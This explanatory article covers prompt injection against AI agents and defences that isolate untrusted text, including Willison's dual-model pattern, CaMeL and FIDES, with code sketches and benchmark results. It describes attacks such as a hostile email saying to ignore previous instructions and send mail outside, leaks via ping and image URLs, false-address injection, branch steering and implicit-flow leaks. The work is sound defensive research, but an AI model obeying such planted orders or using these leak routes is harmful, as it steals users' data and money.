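# Must securing AI agents make them less useful?

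## Why an agent's access is both its use and its risk

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are outside functions that search a mailbox, open a file, pay a bill or send a message, and the agent uses them with its user's accounts and permissions. It also reads a lot of content the user did not write, such as emails, web pages and shared documents. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in that content, hoping to make the agent act against its user.

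Several research groups have proposed isolation designs, which are agent architectures that limit what untrusted content can make an agent do, even if the model fails to resist it. The groups report that their agents still complete most tasks in standard tests. Critics say those tests leave out the open-ended work people want agents for.

### One task and one hostile email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in the Microsoft paper *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give an example that shows most of the difficulties. A user asks an agent to summarise recent emails on Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. An attacker has sent the user an email that tells its reader to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address.

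The model can only produce text. A program around it supplies the user's request and a description of every available tool. The model then writes either an answer for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. If the model requests a search for "Project X", the program runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and passes the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either requests another call or ends the loop by writing a final reply. With a clean inbox, the job might take three turns, one to search, one to send and one to report back.

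With the hostile email in the inbox, the first turn goes the same way. The search returns half a dozen messages, including the attacker's, so the model's input contains two requests, one from the user and one from the attacker. If the model follows the attacker's request, it requests a call to the send tool with the attacker's address. The program runs that call because the user's task also requires sending an email. The agent may then send the manager a good summary, and the user may notice nothing.

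The security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants, according to *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Why the model cannot simply ignore the attacker

The program labels each message by role, such as user or tool. But it then turns the conversation into one string before the model processes it, as Costa and colleagues describe. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens." He coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

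Databases can prevent that attack with prepared statements, which fix the command first and treat whatever the user types as data. Similarly, processors can mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, which stops incoming data from running as code. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, draws both comparisons and finds no equivalent in a language model. The role tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they label. Training teaches the model to give them weight, but nothing outside the model enforces the distinction between commands and data.

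Training has recently helped a good deal. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on browser agents using its model Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the previous model. These rates are low, but an attacker can easily send fifteen emails and can choose the wording after the model has been released. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective".

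A harder problem, which better training may not solve, is that users often want an agent to follow instructions it finds. An agent acts on a third party's text when it learns to use a service from the service's documentation, or logs in because a checkout page requires it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for separating instructions from data, but acknowledges that a blanket ban on following instructions found in data "might be too restrictive for many tasks".

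### The lethal trifecta, and the access behind it

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three features that lets an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. In the Project X example, the mailbox is the private data, incoming mail is the untrusted content, and the send tool is the way out. Removing any one of them would stop the theft, but the user's request needs all three.

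The channels through which an agent can leak data are often hard to spot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that leaked users' conversations in the web address of an invisible image. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but not for the network command "ping". A prompt injection hidden in a code file could use ping to leak passwords and keys as part of a server's name, because looking up the name sends it across the network. According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such leaks by blocking the specific channel. That doesn't protect users who combine tools from different sources themselves.

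The trifecta describes data theft, which is only part of the danger. An agent with a payment tool can lose its user's money without revealing any secrets.

Least privilege is an old security principle for limiting damage of either kind. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as giving a component "only the permissions necessary to perform its intended task". Many agents instead have ambient access, which is standing permission to use many accounts, files and tools, whatever the current task needs. For example, the ChatGPT app in the image attack could contact any server at any time, whether or not the user's request called for it. Part of the reason is that nobody knows an agent's job in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs at installation, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks for and may change halfway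 through the conversation.

In the Project X task, least privilege would remove the agent's access to the calendar, the file store and the bank, so a hijacked agent could do much less harm. But it could still read and send mail, so the trifecta would remain. The permissions have to be finer than a list of tools and let the agent send mail only to the manager. Even then, an attacker would have a little influence, since a hostile email could still distort the summary.

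But agents are more useful with broad access. Anthropic writes that without access to a user's files, command line and network, coding agents "have limited usefulness". Krebs on Security (2026) likewise observes that OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer, is most useful with complete access to the user's digital life. Even people who know the risk can end up granting full access for convenience. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had resolved not to give the company's coding agent full access to his computer but changed his mind after two hours.

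### How researchers measure the trade

Many of the numbers in this dispute come from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains working imitations of a person's accounts, 97 tasks for an agent to carry out in them, and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every task with every attacker goal in the same suite, which gives 629 attack cases.

| Suite | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases | Example of a user task | Example of an attacker goal |
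|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Count today's appointments | Email a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Invite Dora, using the address on her website | Send Alice a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the cheapest top-rated hotel in London | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Pay the bill in a named file | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

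The benchmark has grown since: *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairings.

The two main measures are utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes, and attack success rate, the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code scores each run by inspecting the agent's output and the final state of the mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. For a task like the Project X summary, one check would test whether the manager received it and another whether the outside address received anything. Both can happen in the same run, so the benchmark also reports utility under attack, which counts a task only if the agent completes it with no side effects that serve the attacker.

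Neither measure means much alone. An agent that does nothing, for example, has an attack success rate of zero. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task as well as their other tasks. An isolation design should be compared with the same model running undefended in an ordinary tool loop, rather than with a perfect score, because the best models of 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even when nobody was attacking them.

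### Two positions

On one view, an agent can have firm guarantees against prompt injection and still do nearly everything an undefended agent does, provided the system around the model tracks where data came from and checks each consequential action. Costa and colleagues claim "competitive utility" for their design. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, also from Microsoft, report "higher autonomy without sacrificing utility", where autonomy means acting without asking a human for approval. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is more guarded. It expects system-level mechanisms to prevent "a large swath of attacks" by design, but grants that they can take engineering effort and reduce performance and utility.

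Some people who hold the opposing view argue that an agent needs broad access to give open-ended help, while others argue that it needs the freedom to act on what it reads. They conclude that a design restricting either one would keep agents from doing the work that makes them worth having.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which runs the encrypted messaging app, has warned about how much access agents need. To book a restaurant and tell your friends, she said in remarks carried by Computer Weekly, an agent needs your browser, and "it needs to have access to your contact list and your messages". Her example shows that one small errand can require access to several kinds of private data, but not that the agent must hold all that access permanently, which is what least privilege would change.

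Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that most third-party instructions an agent meets are harmless and useful. They say AgentDojo doesn't show what an agent loses by ignoring them, since by their count only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. After testing ten defences on tasks that do require it, they conclude that existing defences are "still far from real-world deployment". That conclusion covers only existing designs. In *State of the Claw*, Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, goes further and regards the trade-off as inherent in agents, because the features in the trifecta are also the ones that make an agent valuable.

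The camps overlap more than this suggests. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) agree with the critics that an agent often has to revise its plan as it works, and that a plan fixed in advance can fail over something as ordinary as a missing piece of software. Yet they call system-level defences the "skeleton and backbone" of an agent that is both useful and secure. Chaowei Xiao co-wrote both that paper and *AgentDyn*.

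### Three kinds of cost

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different drawbacks of security. The most visible drawback is that a defended agent completes fewer tasks than an undefended one. Kolluri and colleagues put this gap at up to 30% on AgentDojo for earlier designs that enforce strict rules.

Security measures can also take up the user's attention. A system that cannot determine whether an action is safe can prompt the user to decide, but each prompt takes time and makes the user less careful with the next. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them.

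Isolation designs still require extra money, time and engineering work. They tend to use more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and someone has to write and maintain the rules they enforce.

A designer can often exchange one of these drawbacks for another. Suppose a system blocks all outgoing mail once the agent has read a message from a stranger. The attacker gets nothing, but the agent also fails at its task of sending the summary to the user's manager. If the system instead asks the user to approve the email, the agent can send the summary after one interruption. A standing rule that allows mail to the manager would spare the user the question, but someone at the company must write that rule and update it when the manager changes.

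## Separating the planner from untrusted text

In an ordinary tool loop, the model that reads a hostile email also decides which tools to call. Some isolation designs give those two jobs to different models, so the one with access to tools never reads the email.

### Willison's dual-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. A controller between them, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the tools and stores what the tools return.

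The privileged model must direct work on text it never receives, so the controller gives it variable names instead of the text. Suppose the user wants a summary of the latest email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores the text as `VAR1`. The privileged model then requests a summary of `VAR1`. The controller inserts the text into a prompt for the quarantined model, stores the reply as `VAR2` and reports only that the summary is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display `VAR2`. Malicious instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but they never reach the model that has the tools.

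Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then check that the model's answer is on the list and pass it on. An attacker might still cause the wrong choice, but can't write new instructions that way.

He called his own proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The proposal also doesn't protect users whom an attacker persuades to paste hostile text into their own requests.

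Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a weakness Willison had missed. In their example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and mentions that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the address and send the document. But the quarantined model has to read the notes, and hostile text in them can make it return a different address. The agent then carries out the steps it planned, but the document goes to the attacker. Willison (2025) accepted the criticism in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

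### How CaMeL works

The DeepMind researchers' own design, CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), keeps the two models and adds checks on the data passed between steps. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) both describe how it works.

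In CaMeL, a privileged model, here called the planner, receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program for the whole task before any tool runs, whereas the privileged model in Willison's pattern could choose each action after the previous one had finished.

The planner writes the program in a restricted form of Python, a language that models already write well. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the planner can't define its own functions or use recursion. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model with a question and a required type of answer, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the planner never sees it.

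CaMeL's interpreter also attaches a capability to every value, which is a tag that records where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their history, so an address that the quarantined model found in an email still counts as coming from that email. Costa and colleagues' design, FIDES, also combines a quarantined model with tags on data.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function written for that tool. The policy receives the requested call, its arguments and their capabilities, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

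Checking policies at the moment of the call means a program may do a lot of work before a policy stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a security alert and then disconnects the affected computer, a step that needs approval from the incident response team. If the planner left out the approval step, the policy would stop the program only after the investigation. Their extension to CaMeL turns the program into a simplified model of all its possible runs and checks such rules before the first tool call. If some run would break a rule, the planner gets a description of the problem and tries to repair the program.

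### The Project X task as a program

For the Project X summary, the planner might write:

```python
emails = search_emails("Project X")
summary = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Summarise these emails", emails, answer_type=str)
manager = look_up_manager()
send_email(to=manager, subject="Project X", body=summary)
```

The program exists before the search runs, so the attacker's email cannot influence it. The first line retrieves half a dozen messages, including the attacker's, and the interpreter tags them as coming from the mailbox. The quarantined model reads the attacker's order to send the top email to an outside address. It may try to obey, but it has no tools, and whatever it writes becomes the text of `summary`. The address in `manager` comes from the company directory, which the attacker doesn't control. At the last line, the policy for sending email therefore applies to a message with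 a trusted recipient and an untrusted body.

The hostile email can change what the manager reads, although it can't make the agent send a second message or change who receives the first. The summary might leave out a missed deadline, invent one, or include a link to the attacker's website. Capabilities don't prevent this, because a distorted summary and an accurate one come from the same emails and carry the same tags.

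The policy determines whether the agent may send even an honest summary. A company could let the agent send text from the mailbox to any colleague. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a stricter policy, which blocks the agent from sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it. If the manager never received some of the Project X emails, such a policy could block the message the user asked for.

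The policy has more to do when the recipient's address comes from the emails too. Suppose the user wants the summary to go to the project's lead, whose address appears somewhere in the thread. The planner would replace the directory lookup with another question, and send the summary to `lead`:

```python
lead = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the project lead's address", emails,
    answer_type=EmailAddress)
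```

In the hostile email, the attacker can now claim to lead the project. The answer must be an email address, which rules out a paragraph of instructions but not the attacker's own address. With no policy in place, the agent would send the attacker the summary. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would stop this, since the interpreter records that `lead` came from the emails.

In Willison's sketch, the agent sends the message if the address is already known and trusted, and can otherwise ask the user. This works, but the real project lead's address would trigger the same question if it were new. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that separating the models doesn't stop false data, but that tracking data can if the policies are fine-grained enough.

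### What control-flow integrity guarantees

In conventional software, control-flow integrity means that a program can follow only the paths that a predefined policy permits. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapt the idea to agents. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. CaMeL has this property even without any policies, because untrusted text can fill in the program's variables but can't add lines to it.

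A plan can contain choices, however, and untrusted text can influence which one the program takes. The planner might have written this ending for the Project X task:

```python
late = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Do these emails report a missed deadline?", emails,
    answer_type=bool)
if late:
    send_email(to=manager, subject="Project X is late", body=summary)
else:
    save_file("project_x.txt", summary)
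```

The attacker can lie about a deadline to control whether the manager gets an alarming email or none. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, a term from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which applies CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. Branch steering doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because the planner wrote both branches.

The value of the guarantee therefore depends on what the plan contains. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report an extreme case from rerunning CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. One task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner can't predict what the file will contain, so it wrote a loop with an instruction for each tool. With policies switched off, an attacker who controlled the file could choose among the tools. Attacks on this task succeeded in two runs without the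 agent departing from its plan, because the plan allowed almost anything.

Most of AgentDojo's attacks are easier to stop. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 attack cases in the banking suite by what the attacker needs. In 97, the attack requires a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would not normally contain, so keeping the planner away from untrusted text is generally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the program's own tool calls could serve the attacker, for example because the user's task already involves sending money.

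Even in those 47 cases, CaMeL without policies resisted all 141 attacks over three repetitions with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and 138 of 141 with the model MiMo-v2.5. This is probably because most of the benchmark's attacks give the agent orders. An attacker who knew that the planner would never read those orders would have more reason to plant a believable false address or account number.

The guarantee also assumes that the request is trustworthy. This assumption is reasonable when the request comes straight from the user, but Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when one agent writes another agent's request.

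### Leaks the interpreter misses

Policies can protect data only if the capabilities they check are correct, and Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes gets them wrong. Their main example concerns implicit flows, in which a program reveals a secret through what it does, without copying it.

Suppose a program sends an outsider the word "rich" only if a customer's bank balance exceeds some threshold. The message doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals something about it. CaMeL catches this simple case. The condition depends on secret data, so the interpreter treats the actions inside the branch as depending on it too, and refuses to send the email. But a program can leak the same fact in a roundabout way:

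```python
below = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold:
    below = False
if below:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(to=outsider, body="rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, the program sets `below` to false, and the interpreter marks `below` as secret. The program then skips the line that would have changed `rich`, so the interpreter doesn't update the tag on `rich`. That variable is still marked public, although its value now reveals the secret, and the email goes out. If the balance is below the threshold, `rich` becomes false and no email goes out. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. It affects any system that updates tags only for the lines a program runs.

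This gap affects trust as well as secrecy. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that a variable can keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined its value.

The danger is limited because an attacker who can only send emails can't insert these lines into the plan. The planner would have to write something similar by accident, which could happen because programmers often set a default value and then change it under some condition. Even then, the attacker could use only the leaks the plan happened to contain.

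Garby and colleagues mention another fault only in a footnote, but it looks harder to dismiss. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted. Programs insert values this way whenever they compose a message from a template.

They also criticise how CaMeL retries failed programs, using ordinary Python code outside the interpreter to ask the planner for another attempt. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt may depend on a secret, so each failure can reveal one bit about it, and the tags don't carry over to the next attempt. With enough retries, a program could leak the whole secret. CaMeL censors the error messages that reach the planner, but this gives no formal guarantee.

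In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) list other indirect channels, such as how long a program takes or how often a loop runs. For example, if a program contacts a website once for each unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log.

Correcting the tagging errors wouldn't require changing how work is divided between the planner and the quarantined model. Peters-Gill and colleagues take this view of implicit flows. They accept that their extension of CaMeL inherits the fault, but argue that their reasoning about control flow still holds for an interpreter that tracks dependencies properly. Their version avoids the leak through retries because it doesn't retry failed programs. Timing is harder to deal with because the tags don't cover it.

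Garby and colleagues built an alternative, a small programming language for agents called LLMbda, to show that the tracking can be made sound. It comes with computer-checked proofs of noninterference, which roughly means that secret inputs can't influence public results and untrusted inputs can't influence trusted results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. This is stronger than control-flow integrity and rules out some of the branch steering that CaMeL permits. An agent written in LLMbda can still retry, but it rehearses on invented data first, so errors during the rehearsal reveal nothing about the user's real accounts.

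With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 36 of 48 runs of the banking tasks, partly because its planner can use endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat specific untrusted data as trusted. Across three models, attackers succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs, both on one task that relied on endorsement. The user had asked the agent to make a payment according to instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proofs don't cover these attacks because the program deliberately trusted the file.

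### What the headline result leaves open

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2025 that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The difference of about seven tasks is a small loss in exchange for control-flow integrity, though there is a good deal that the two percentages don't show.

CaMeL needs to know the format of a tool's output in advance, because its planner writes code for results it hasn't seen. An undefended agent can work out the format by looking at the result. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't specify return formats, and Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the original evaluation of CaMeL, like their own, had to add them. They consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

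The result also depends heavily on the model. Odersky and colleagues reproduce CaMeL's original scores for two models of the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini at its high reasoning setting:

| Suite | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 62.5% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 81.4% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 68.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 74.3% |

These appear to be scores under attack, since 1.4% matches 2 of the travel suite's 140 attack cases but can't be a share of its 20 tasks. Pooling the four suites gives about 76% for o4-mini-high and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably scored so low on travel because it had trouble writing programs that worked. The design doesn't make such a low score inevitable, since o4-mini-high completed most of the same cases with it.

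The attack results varied much less. The table shows only one successful attack across all these runs, in the banking suite. Garby and colleagues discuss two successful attacks in the original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment according to a document, a case CaMeL's developers had excluded from the threats they meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that contained the attacker's recommendation, and AgentDojo's automatic check counted the quotation as a success.

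We also can't tell from the headline figure why the remaining tasks failed. A task can fail because the planner's program didn't anticipate what the tools returned, or because a policy blocked a step that the task needed. Peters-Gill and colleagues blame the fixed plan for most of the failures in their own tests, but they ran CaMeL with no policies. Tallam and Miller, who work at a security company, give a lower completion rate of 67% and attribute many of the failures to a default policy that treats all untrusted data as equally risky.

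Later reruns suggest that policies can reduce task completion far more than the separation does. Garby and colleagues found that turning policies on cut the number of banking runs CaMeL completed from 32 of 48 to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 of 48 to 18 with MiMo-v2.5. They also cite another group's test in which CaMeL, with policies on, completed 7 of the 21 Slack tasks.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, tested CaMeL's released code on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because its code needed an adapter to run in the test.

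The banking suite is also a hard test for policies. Several of its tasks require the agent to read a file and move money accordingly, and a rule against sending money based on an untrusted file will block legitimate bills as well as forged ones. When Garby and colleagues removed their agent's ability to endorse such files, its score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26 of 48 runs.

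## Labelling data and blocking unsafe flows

A rule against paying account numbers that come from strangers is harder to enforce than to write, because an agent may copy a stranger's text, summarise it or mix it with other data before using it. Information-flow control handles this by attaching a label to each piece of data, carrying the labels along as the agent works, and checking them before each tool call. CaMeL's capabilities are a detailed form of label. Microsoft's FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, uses simpler labels and doesn't make the planner write its whole program in advance.

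### The label lattice

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, worked out the rules for combining labels in ordinary programs, long before language models existed. The model has a set of labels and a relation that defines when information with one label may flow to a place with another. In a military system, for example, confidential information may flow into a secret file, but secret information may not flow into a confidential one.

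When a program adds a number labelled A to a number labelled B, the sum gets the join of A and B, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Denning derives this rule from consistency. If the sum could go somewhere that the first number could not, a program could add zero to the first number and send it there anyway, so the join has to be at least as restrictive as each input. It need not be stricter, because a program could send both numbers separately to any place that allows each of them and add them there. A finite set of labels that follows these rules and has a lowest label forms a mathematical structure called a lattice.

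Costa and colleagues give each piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label (public or secret). Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and anything made partly from secret data is secret.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies the rule to a known attack on coding agents. An attacker opens an issue in a public code repository and asks for information from a private one. The issue is labelled public and untrusted, and the private files are labelled secret and trusted. Once an agent has read both, the join labels its context untrusted and secret, and a policy stops it from posting in public. An agent that works with only public or only private repositories can finish without interruption. The result depends on the starting labels, and a private repository can contain text copied from outside, which this scheme would label trusted.

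### Joining two lists of readers

Most documents in an office are open to some people and closed to others, so "secret" is too crude a label. A confidentiality label can list everyone who may read the data. The join of two labels is then the intersection of their lists, because only someone who may read both sources may read something made from both.

Microsoft's example has no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco has written to Alex because he is curious about the figures, which he isn't yet allowed to see. The permitted readers of each email are its sender and recipients, so the agent's reply gets this label:

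{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

Marco is not on the list, so the agent can't send him the reply without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in, the result would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have replied on its own.

The label depends on what the agent has read, not on what it writes. A reply telling Marco only that Alex will be in touch next week would get the same label as one that quoted the sales figures. FIDES must label output this conservatively because there is no precise way to tell which parts of a model's input affected its output. In an ordinary tool loop, where everything stays in one conversation, the labels can only become more restrictive and eventually block harmless actions too, a problem called label creep.

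### How FIDES keeps the planner's context clean

FIDES slows this process by hiding data from the planner. When a tool returns a field whose label is more restrictive than that of the planner's context, FIDES hides the field's contents in a variable, as Willison's controller does. In the Project X task, the planner would see that the search found half a dozen emails, along with any fields labelled trusted, but not the text of the messages, so its context would stay trusted.

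The planner still works one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent loop, and receives the structure of each result before choosing the next call.

A FIDES planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also ask a quarantined model a question about the variable, and the answer goes into a new variable whose label combines the labels of all the inputs. If neither is enough, the planner can inspect the variable. The text then enters the planner's context, which takes on the text's label for the rest of the task. A planner that inspects one untrusted email can still read and answer questions, but it loses access to most tools that change anything.

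### Two policies for tool calls

FIDES checks each tool call against policies based on these labels. Kolluri and colleagues call the main ones "trusted action" and "permitted flow". Trusted action allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the planner decided on it in a trusted context. Permitted flow lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Permitted flow alone doesn't prevent prompt injection. A hijacked agent could still send messages, but only to people who were already allowed to see the contents. Trusted action prevents a hijacking from leading to any consequential call, but it also blocks legitimate calls that follow from something the agent has read.

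For their tests, Costa and colleagues matched the policies to the tools:

- Payments, bookings, password changes and deletions had to satisfy trusted action.
- Emails, chat messages and new calendar events had to satisfy either policy.
- Adding people to an existing calendar event had to satisfy both.

They also made permitted flow reject messages containing untrusted links, since a link can carry stolen data in its address.

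The planner has the quarantined model write the Project X summary, then requests an email to the manager with the summary variable as its body. The planner has read none of the emails, so the call satisfies trusted action, even if the manager never received some of them. Costa and colleagues assume that a disclosure is intentional if it was decided on in a trusted context, and here the user did ask for it. If the planner had inspected the emails first, only permitted flow could have approved the message, and only if the manager was allowed to read every email used in the summary.

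The tested version of the trusted action policy checks the planner's context but ignores the labels on a call's arguments, so it doesn't stop the false-address attack that works against Willison's pattern. If the quarantined model finds an account number in an untrusted file, the policy allows the payment even if an attacker has replaced the number. FIDES can support a stricter policy that requires a trusted account number or a trusted recipient, but the results below don't include one.

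### Is there a meeting request?

Hiding text works well if the planner can choose its next step without reading it. Costa and colleagues give an example where it can't. The user asks the agent to read the top three emails, check whether any requests a meeting, and create a calendar event if so. The planner can't decide whether to create an event without reading the emails, but reading them exposes it to any instructions they contain.

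FIDES can instead reveal a very small answer, much like the choice from a fixed list that Willison's pattern allows:

1. The planner calls the email tool, and FIDES stores the emails in variables.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and requires a yes/no answer.
3. The planner inspects the answer and stops if it is "no".
4. If it is "yes", the planner asks the quarantined model for the date, time and participants, which go into another variable.
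5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The software that runs the quarantined model enforces the yes/no format through constrained decoding, which at each step lets the model choose only tokens that fit the format.

FIDES records the format as part of the label, and ranks formats by how much information they can carry. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, a choice from eight options at most three, and free text has no fixed limit. Strictly speaking, the planner's context contains untrusted data after step 3, but Costa and colleagues argue that one bit is unlikely to deliver a prompt injection, so a policy can reasonably allow the calendar call.

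Branch steering is still possible, so an attacker can hide a real meeting or invent one and choose its details. The attacker can't make the agent forward the mailbox, because the planner didn't include that among the possible outcomes. Costa and colleagues also suggest letting the quarantined model choose whether to schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. That would weaken the protection, because a hostile email could make the model choose forwarding. A short list of options limits how many things an attacker can cause, but someone still has to check that each one is acceptable.

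*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) bases a whole design on restricted answers. The quarantined agent may send the privileged agent only certain types of data, such as a choice from a fixed list, and never free text. It can send several values at once if each is of an allowed type, and the application's designer decides which types to allow.

However, the label limits the size of each answer but not the total information the answers reveal. Under the join rule, a context containing ten yes/no answers has the same label as a context containing one. This matters more for secrets than for prompt injection, because a series of yes/no answers can reveal a long secret, while an attacker would struggle to build an instruction out of answers to questions they didn't choose.

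Garby and colleagues object that these exceptions are hard to audit. If a policy lets a yes/no answer through, nobody can tell from that run whether the answer was a harmless simplification or a real leak. They make the same complaint about how FIDES treats secrets. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which covers the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. It therefore doesn't rule out implicit flows like the one in their bank balance example.

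Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee deliberately. To block such inferences too, FIDES would have to bar the agent from almost any tool with publicly visible effects once it had used a tool that might return secrets. They consider that too restrictive and point out that phone and browser security tools have made the same compromise.

### What FIDES completed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on AgentDojo in 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as both the planner and the quarantined model. They left out constrained answers, which they judged unnecessary for most of the benchmark's tasks, so the results don't test the method used in the meeting example.

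They compared FIDES with an undefended agent and a basic planner. The basic planner is an ordinary tool loop with labels and policy checks added, but no variables for hiding data. The table gives the share of tasks each completed when nobody was attacking, averaged over five runs. The last column is a simple average of the four suites.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
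|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Basic planner with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The basic planner does not protect its context, so labels can make it much less useful. Once it reads an untrusted message, it can no longer make payments or invite people to a channel, and its Slack score falls from 93.3% to 20.0%. FIDES recovers more than a third of that loss. Travel is the exception. Many of its tasks need only tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, so the policies don't lower the basic planner's score there, while GPT-4o's difficulty with variables hurt FIDES's performance.

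Costa and colleagues inspected the tasks that FIDES failed and found that most failures were intended. In a banking task, for example, reading an untrusted file blocked the required payment. Other failures were mistakes by the model. In one Slack task, the planner listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and the untrusted channel names restricted what it could do next. The planner also mixed up variable names.

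The security results were much better. The attacks used AgentDojo's "tool knowledge" method, in which the attacker knows the agent's tools and specifies which to call. The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and 21 against FIDES without policies, where nothing stopped the planner from inspecting a hostile message and obeying it. With policies on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or the basic planner.

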